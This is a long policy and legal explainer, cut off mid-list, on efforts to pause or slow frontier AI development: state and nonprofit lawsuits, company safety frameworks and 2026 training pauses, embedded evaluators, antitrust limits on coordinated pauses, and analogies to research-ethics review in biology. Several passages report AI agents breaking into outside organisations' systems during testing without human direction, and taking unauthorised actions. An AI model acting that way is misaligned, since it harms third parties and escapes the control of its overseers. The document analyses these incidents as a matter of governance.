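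West Virginia, at least, doesn't seem eager to halt AI research. Its attorney general, JB McCuskey, said the lawsuits are not meant to impede AI, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Coordinated lawsuits like these often end in a settlement. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children. If OpenAI settles too, it will probably accept new protections for teenagers more readily than a limit on self-improving models.

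*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) discussed the eight lawsuits on 4 December, seven weeks after they were filed. Texas has also sued OpenAI, but the attorney general's statement in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) describes claims about deceiving consumers and doesn't mention a halt to development.

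In the broadest lawsuit, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies partly on cases in which AI agents attacked outside systems without human direction.

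California's unfair competition law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and lets a court stop a practice that a company has only proposed to begin. The practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No statute bans either by name. Athrappully (2026) explains in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs instead argue that the companies violate California's public policies on safe frontier AI, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers.

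### What the plaintiffs have to show

A private plaintiff first needs standing, a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. Under the unfair competition law, the plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with harm from the companies' models, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in 2023, in a dispute between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, as long as the organisation had not spent the money on the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter, so the nonprofits had good reason to sue in a state court. Attorneys general don't have to meet this requirement, because consumer-protection statutes authorise them to sue for the public.

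A California judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer while the case continues. A strong showing on one point can partly make up for a weaker one on the other. In Florida, the plaintiff must show a substantial likelihood of success, irreparable harm, no adequate alternative such as damages, and a benefit to the public interest. Florida appeals courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government enforces laws that protect the public, which gives Uthmeier some advantage, but he still has to show that the state will probably win.

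To obtain a permanent order, a plaintiff has to win the case and show that the unlawful conduct is likely to continue or happen again. The order must also fit the violation. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge could make it correct its advertising or restrict the service for children. Stopping its research on new models would do little to fix that problem. The nuisance claims are a better basis for a ban on development, but only if the plaintiffs can connect the danger to development.

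The companies will probably argue that the worst harms are speculative. Courts have rejected lawsuits based on fears of catastrophe before. In 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2010, partly because a speculative fear of future harm didn't give them standing.

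The nonprofits have better evidence than the collider's opponents had. The physicists at the collider had reviewed the risk and found no danger, whereas AI agents have already broken into real systems and the companies' own leaders have warned of disaster. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* cites a 2025 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggesting a 25% chance that AI development leads to disastrous outcomes. But his estimate covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from one company's next model, or how much would remain if developers outside the lawsuit continued.

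Courts can also act before a disaster. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical-waste site beside the village of Wilsonville, after experts testified that the chemicals would probably escape or explode. One judge added that courts should accept a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe. That reasoning would greatly help the plaintiffs in the AI cases, but it came in a separate opinion that doesn't bind other courts. The waste site was also a known hazard in one place, where engineers could examine it.

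Courts have stopped an experiment before. In 1984 a federal judge blocked University of California scientists from releasing genetically modified bacteria onto a potato field, and an appeals court upheld that part of his order the next year. A statute required the National Institutes of Health to study the test's environmental effects before approving it, and the agency had not done so properly. The scientists carried out the test in 1987, after further review. No comparable federal statute requires a government agency to approve a frontier training run, so plaintiffs can't win simply by showing that officials skipped a required step.

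The companies could also argue that California's legislature already decided how to regulate frontier models when it passed SB 53, a transparency law. In 1999 the state's Supreme Court held that judges can't use the unfair competition law to forbid conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. SB 53 doesn't expressly permit dangerous development, so this defence isn't certain to succeed. But a judge might hesitate to base a ban on a transparency law, and California courts can decline cases that would require them to settle complex policy questions.

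A California statute in force since January 2026 would make the companies' defence harder. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove that the harm happened and that the company is legally responsible for it.

Even a judge willing to grant the order would find it hard to write. The nonprofits want to stop models "more capable" than current ones, but a new model may be better at mathematics and worse at medical advice. The judge would have to choose a measure of capability and decide whether a company could still improve an existing model by connecting it to better tools. If the order didn't clearly say whether this was allowed, the judge would have trouble punishing a company for doing it.

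### Free speech, code and research

The companies may also raise the First Amendment. Federal courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption code. That opinion lost its force when the court agreed to rehear the case, but another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

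Protection for code has limits, because code also makes machines do things. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but found that the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Such a restriction must serve a substantial government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, a test that is easier for the government to meet than the one for censorship.

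Most limits on frontier training would probably face this easier test, if courts treated training as speech at all. Running 100,000 chips for two months is more like operating a factory than publishing a book. A developer could reply that it chooses the training data and shapes how the model answers people, much as an editor does. This argument is strongest for open-weight developers, because they publish the result. It is weaker for the companies in the nonprofits' lawsuit, which keep the weights of their leading models secret.

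An order that stopped researchers from publishing their findings would be much harder to defend. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to block a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, relying on a statute that restricts nuclear information. It dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar material. Courts have generally protected experiments less than publications. The Supreme Court has never recognised a separate constitutional right to do research, and governments have long restricted experiments that are dangerous or involve human subjects.

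Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept the defence that they are, and allowed claims that the company's chatbot was a defective product to go ahead. OpenAI is now asking a federal court in the same state to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting. It argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A win for OpenAI would weaken claims that it sold a defective product, but would not prevent a state from suing over false advertising.

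Of the three orders, the one the eight states requested is probably the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. A judge who allowed only models "aligned with human values" would have to decide which values count. If the judge meant that a model should not break into computers, the judge could name that conduct in the order. But OpenAI could object to an order that also covered a model's stated opinions, on the grounds that the government was choosing which views an AI system may express.

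## Limits that AI companies set themselves

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted some of their own work, though no court had halted a frontier training run. Companies are supposed to make such decisions under their safety frameworks, but the frameworks account for only part of what the two companies stopped that year.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will not continue without certain safeguards. The process usually has four steps.

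1. The company names a dangerous ability and the level at which it becomes a serious concern, such as helping someone with basic technical training to build a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that ability, preferably during training as well as before release.
3. If the tests find the ability, or can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards. Some restrict what users can do, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Others protect the weights from theft.
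4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back or stops developing it.

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that in February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned chief executive Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into levels inspired by American biosafety standards. A level 2 model could give instructions for such weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could give substantial help to someone with basic technical knowledge.

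If Claude had reached level 3, Anthropic would have had to block dangerous answers and protect the model better. If it couldn't do so immediately, it would have had to weaken the model or postpone the release. Amodei ordered more tests, even though he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

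The framework worked as intended, but this was an easy case because the tests produced clear results within days. In May 2025 Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards to a newer model because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. A company can go a long time without being able to show that the risk is either low or high, and a simple rule to stop if a model is dangerous doesn't cover that situation.

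### What triggers a halt, and who decides

Companies revise their frameworks often. The table compares the versions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 with Anthropic's version of February 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Safety Framework |
| What halts training | A "critical" ability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards | No ability by itself; the company may delay if it has a significant lead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe | No automatic halt; the company judges whether the risk is acceptable |
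| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's internal review bodies |
| Who can change the policy | Company leaders, overseen by the board committee | The board, after consulting a trust whose members own no shares | Google |

OpenAI's rule is the strictest as written, and it was tested when Astra reached the critical level. After the slowdown in August, OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged its own safeguards good enough. The rule allowed some time for safety work, but it let OpenAI decide when that work was finished.

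All three companies also take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly. Google DeepMind describes its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry, and says they will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

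SB 53 makes a published framework partly enforceable in California, but a company can write a separate document for the state. Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic submits one document for the law and keeps another for its real decisions. California may find it difficult to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

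### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised regular reports on the risks of its models, a public list of safety goals and more outside review.

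The main argument for the change was that a pause by one company would do little good if less careful developers carried on. The old policy also implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models' weights against state-backed hackers once the models reached certain abilities, which it expected to happen probably within two years. Anthropic saw no realistic way to do that in time without stopping development, possibly for years. Evidence of danger might stay ambiguous throughout such a pause, so governments and rivals might not treat the pause as a warning.

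The old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, and it mentioned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers made none. Many people outside the company still understood it as a firm promise. The policy never stopped a training run, but it did change what Anthropic worked on. Many teams had to cooperate to make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), and they probably would have given this lower priority without a written requirement. The same requirements may have drawn attention away from more ordinary security work.

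Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had helped create the race they now used as an excuse. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports his view that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This criticism applies better to the industry as a whole than to Anthropic, since Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. Anthropic's timing was still awkward, because Amodei had published a 19,000-word essay on AI's risks to civilisation in January, as The Next Web points out.

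A more serious objection is that the new policy lets Anthropic avoid pausing when rivals are close behind. That is when the company has the most to lose by pausing, and so when a promise to pause is most useful. Defenders of the policy can reply that Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway, and that an honest policy is better than one nobody intends to keep. They may be right about what Anthropic would have done, but outsiders lost a clear standard for judging the company if it didn't pause.

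### What companies stopped in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. Anthropic found its break-ins when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed three break-ins from May only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

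OpenAI and Anthropic then announced a series of pauses and delays.

| Announced | What the company stopped | Trigger | Length | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in and early results on Astra | Two weeks for reinforcement learning; the large run waited until 28 August | OpenAI resumed both |
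| 31 August | Anthropic: reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Incidents it had reported in late July | Several weeks | Anthropic resumed training |
| 25 September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Security incidents, including an agent that reached an outside chatbot during training | No published end date | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
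| 28 September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Staff concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Indefinite | OpenAI released the later GPT-6.2 instead |
| 26 October, with details on 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to the company; it wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still in force |
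| 30 November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to help build a more capable one | Concern about recursive self-improvement | 14 days after training ends | Trial under way |
| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of some new frontier models | Safeguards against misuse not yet good enough | Until they improve | Still in force |

In the August row for Anthropic, "environment" means a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the affected work as training of unreleased models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety work during its own August pause.

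It is unclear when OpenAI's September pause ended. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI posted on 30 November, refers to the pause in the past tense and says it came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so at least some work on its leading models had continued or resumed by then.

Anthropic is delaying one large run and continuing its smaller research projects. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, the company may delay the run again if its security and alignment are still not good enough in January. The 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. Anthropic can use such a model for safety and security research during the wait, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

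An outsider could not have predicted this list from either framework. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but nine months later it delayed its most important training run even though no incident had forced it to. OpenAI had a written rule about critical abilities, but it also stopped work over incidents involving poor containment and unauthorised behaviour. Public pressure, worried employees and the judgement of a few executives probably mattered at least as much as the written thresholds.

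### How much the delays slowed research

These pauses covered parts of AI development that no American statute restricts, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and internal use. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

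Six weeks is a significant delay for a company whose closest American rivals are often only a few months behind or ahead. Anthropic had accepted a longer delay earlier in the year. Amodei wrote on X that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him calling the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays".

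Delaying a large training run may delay research by much less time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Researchers can keep running small experiments while they wait, then start the large run with a better method. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development, but the overall delay to research is clearly shorter than six weeks.

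A short wait before each new model starts helping with research could do more, because it applies again and again. Suppose the new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the old one. A 14-day wait then delays the next model by

$$14\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right) \text{ days.}$$

The delay is just over two days if the new model is 1.2 times as fast, and a week if it is twice as fast. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, kept up throughout AI's takeover of its own development, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

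Outsiders also have trouble checking that a delay happened. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. But it adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the filing for its share sale on 26 October, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The post reasonably concludes that Anthropic did move something, though nobody outside the company can confirm the dates.

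The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because the company decides which research counts as safety work. A project that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. An engineer who improves how a model follows instructions could honestly describe the work as improving either safety or usefulness.

AI companies continued to release new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace. It released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba also released flagship models in November. A pause in training doesn't immediately affect sales, because a company can keep selling its finished models.

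A pause in training can even free up scarce chips to serve customers, which recovers some of the cost of pausing. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. That shortage doesn't show that OpenAI paused for commercial reasons.

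The later pauses, like OpenAI's in August, were not binding, because each company could end its own. But they show that companies in a close race will sometimes give up weeks of work, and perhaps months in the case of Mythos.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI promised something similar. The White House Accord later called for its signatories to have outside auditors or evaluators.

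Anthropic acted on its promise in October with METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company encourages its staff to speak to the METR researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

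Only METR has access at this level. Some other evaluators receive more information than an ordinary tester and may publish without approval. The lowest level is for narrow reviews, such as those by the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, and these evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

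An evaluator with this kind of access can solve some of the problems with voluntary pauses. METR's staff could see whether a large training run had started, or whether engineers were using a new model during the 14-day wait. They could also check data such as OpenAI's published loss figures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that third parties can't verify these figures because OpenAI calculates them with its own internal code.

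Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its reports, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the reason.

METR's study of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic began before the October announcement and had broader terms. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't judge it. Thezvi argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

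Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison helps explain the evaluators' access but overstates their power. American bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and a bank can't send them away. METR's staff can publish a warning or leave in protest, but they can't stop a training run. A company that depends on METR's good opinion may still heed a warning, especially now that Anthropic has public shareholders who would read it too.

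### Competition law and joint slowdowns

OpenAI complained in its November post that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. An agreement between the companies would be an obvious solution. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. But such agreements can break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

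In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that pauses AI development on its own makes no agreement, so it usually stays within the law even if its rivals then independently do the same. The legal risk begins when competitors agree on how long to wait or which models to hold back. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output. For many others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A plaintiff would probably call a joint pause a limit on output, while the companies would call it a safety standard.

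Wanting to make AI safer might not be enough to justify an agreement between companies to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy, dangerous work, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who say that racing makes their products unsafe would be making a similar argument. They would have a better chance if they could show that a narrow standard gives customers safer products and leaves companies free to compete on everything else.

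Authorities have also challenged agreements that slow down research. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. In both cases the authorities accused companies of delaying a safer technology, whereas AI developers would be delaying one they consider dangerous. That difference would help them, but EU law expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, so they would have to show that the benefits justified an exception.

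Encouragement from a president or a minister doesn't make an agreement lawful. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by citing federal officials' approval, because Congress had not authorised it. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a joint pause that companies negotiated under the White House Accord.

Companies can reduce their antitrust risk in several ways. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement, although customers or rivals could still sue for triple damages. They can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them down, because American courts protect lobbying even when competitors do it together. They can also share safety research and methods for testing models without sharing their training schedules or release dates. A common test that each company applies for itself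 is much easier to defend than an agreed date for starting the next training run.

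## Ethics review and restraint among scientists

An AI developer can usually start a training run without asking anyone outside the company. A medical researcher who wants to test a drug on patients must first get approval from a committee, and a biologist who works with dangerous viruses may need it from several.

### What an institutional review board examines

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects before it begins. The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It can approve a project, require changes or reject it. To approve a project, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. It also checks how the researchers choose participants, obtain consent and protect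 privacy.

These rules apply to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). Universities that take federal grants therefore have to comply. A company spending its own money usually doesn't have to, unless it is testing something like a medical device.

Building a model also rarely involves a human subject in the legal sense. Stanford's *Human Subject* (2021) gives the federal definition as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A developer who collects web pages doesn't interact with their authors, and public posts generally don't count as private. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, concluded in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that exemptions for existing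 data can cover much AI research. Regulators wrote those exemptions before very large datasets were common, so researchers can follow the rules without adequately protecting the people in the data.

Extending IRB review to every AI project would still not control dangerous abilities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks of research. A board with authority over GPT-6 Astra could have asked how OpenAI handled personal data but could not have refused the project on the grounds that the model might learn to break into computers. The advisory committee found the rule one-sided, because boards may count benefits to society but not harms to it.

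Rules for medical products are an exception because they treat data as a human subject. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) therefore tells its researchers that training a model to detect disease can require IRB review even if nobody can identify the patients. Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* also requires review of all AI research, though most projects may then qualify for an exemption.

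AI experiments are much more likely to need ethics review when people use or talk to the AI, but review doesn't always prevent trouble. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum to see whether they changed people's minds. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand, but its advice wasn't binding. After the forum's moderators complained, the university issued a warning and the researchers decided not to publish.

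### From recombinant DNA to gain-of-function research

Biologists have accepted limits meant to protect the public as well as research participants. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have respected it.

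The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the risk. More dangerous experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. They also thought a few experiments should not go ahead.

In 1976 NIH turned these recommendations into conditions for its grants. Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tested a recombinant-DNA treatment on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval, and lost some of his federal funding. Congress considered laws that would also have bound private companies, but passed none. British law required laboratories from 1978 to notify the safety regulator before they carried out genetic manipulation. NIH relaxed its rules within a few years, as experience suggested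 that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared.

NIH is now replacing these rules. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), an institution that receives any NIH money would have to apply the new biosafety policy to all its covered research, whoever pays for it. A university couldn't avoid the policy by finding a private donor for one risky project.

The dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other biological agent new or stronger abilities, has lasted much longer. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work in January 2012 and extended it to about a year. The US government stopped funding some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses in 2014, then allowed funding again in 2017 with an extra review. President Trump ordered a stricter policy in May 2025,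 but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

The new rules finally appeared in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. They prohibit federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which includes making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment where this could seriously harm society. An independent body must review any project that might fall into this category before an agency can fund it. Researchers who unexpectedly find that their work may qualify as dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its current federal funding for violations and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years.

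Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review groups. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, projects already identified as potentially dangerous remain paused until NIH sets its detailed requirements.

The ban mostly does not cover privately funded work. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must report privately funded gain-of-function research, but one that receives none is only encouraged to adopt similar checks. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require a new statute.

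The policy also permits purely computational research unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. Someone could therefore use AI to design a more dangerous virus without breaching the policy, but could not use federal money to make the virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

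### What made the limits enforceable

Biology has several features that help governments enforce limits. AI research shares only some of them.

| Feature | Biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Governments pay for much of the research and can withdraw grants | Companies pay for the largest training runs |
| Licensed facilities | US laboratories must register before they hold certain dangerous pathogens | US developers need no licence to train a model |
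| Few laboratories | Only a small number of groups could do the postponed experiments in 1974 | Few companies train frontier models, but many groups can modify open-weight ones |
| Commercial pressure | Almost none in 1974 | Very strong |

Funding conditions strongly constrain university biologists because losing federal grants can end a career. They would hardly affect a frontier AI developer that raises billions of dollars from investors. Governments could attach similar conditions to the AI services they buy, but government purchases make up a smaller share of such a company's income than NIH grants do of many biologists' budgets.

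Registration is a stronger limit because it applies to private laboratories and privately funded work too. American law makes it a crime to hold pathogens such as Ebola virus without registering. Inspectors can look for a pathogen because it is a physical material. A model's weights are a file that anyone can copy, so the nearest equivalent in AI is the large cluster of chips needed to train the model.

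The main similarity between AI and the biology of 1974 is that few organisations work at the frontier. Berg could reach most of the relevant scientists with one letter, and the leaders of the main AI companies could meet in one room. But AI companies would lose customers by holding back, whereas Berg's colleagues lost a few months of academic priority. After a meeting at Asilomar in 2017, hundreds of AI researchers endorsed safety principles, including that developers should avoid a race that cuts corners on safety. No funder or regulator turned these principles into conditions, as NIH had done for biology in 1976.

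### Conferences and universities

Conference organisers have some influence over AI researchers, who publish much of their work at conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began asking authors to describe the possible effects of their work on society. Reviewers could refer papers to ethics specialists. The organisers rejected only a handful of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds that year. In 2021, technical reviewers flagged about 3% of submissions, and ethics reviewers mostly asked for changes such as a fuller discussion of risks or better documentation of data.

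NeurIPS replaced its compulsory impact statement with a checklist in 2021. ICML, another large conference, later began requiring an impact statement, but it lets authors use a standard text saying that nothing needs special mention. Such a requirement may make some authors think about harm, but others can meet it in seconds.

Conference review also comes too late to stop dangerous research. By the time reviewers see a paper, the authors have usually finished the experiments and may have posted the results online. A company that never submits a paper on its frontier model doesn't face this review.

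Stanford University moved the review to an earlier stage. Researchers applying to one of its AI grant programmes had to describe their project's risks to society and explain how they would reduce them. They couldn't receive the money until a panel of academics from several fields had reviewed the project. The review covered harms to society that an institutional review board (IRB) isn't allowed to consider.

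In a 2021 evaluation, Michael Bernstein and his colleagues reported on the scheme's first year. The panel asked for further work on 10 of 35 smaller proposals. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% thought the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. These results are better than those reported for conferences, but they come from the team that ran the scheme and rely partly on self-reports. The projects were also far smaller than a frontier training run.

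### Withholding models and papers

Scientists can also restrain themselves by limiting what they publish. In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay allowed time for study, but it didn't prevent others from building a very similar model. In August 2019, two recent graduates released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. A frontier model now costs far more to reproduce, so withholding one can delay outsiders for longer. More recently, Anthropic held back Mythos for several months in 2026.

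Biologists have had similar difficulties. A US advisory board asked the two bird-flu teams to leave important details out of their papers. Officials struggled to find a way to give those details to flu researchers who needed them without releasing them to everyone. The board changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and journals published both papers in 2012.

Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA from many forms of life. In 2025 its developers deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data, and the model performed poorly on those viruses. But they also published its weights, so others could train it further on the missing data.

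Withholding results doesn't stop the research behind them. In 2023, OpenAI published almost nothing about GPT-4's size or training, citing both safety and competition. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more, and secrecy makes it harder for them to check a company's safety claims.

### China's ethics committees

China has the most extensive ethics-review rules for AI research itself. Its government consulted on a draft in August 2025 and issued trial measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. The measures cover research and development in China that may pose ethical risks in areas such as human dignity, public order, health or the environment. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a translation that describes the review process.

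1. Universities, companies and other organisations that work on AI set up an ethics committee. If they have none, they use an outside service centre.
2. The project leader submits a plan that describes the algorithms, data, expected uses and risks, and how the team would handle an emergency.
3. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse.
4. It reviews approved projects at least once a year in most cases, and can suspend or end them if the risks change.

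Three kinds of work also need a second review by experts whom the authorities appoint:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
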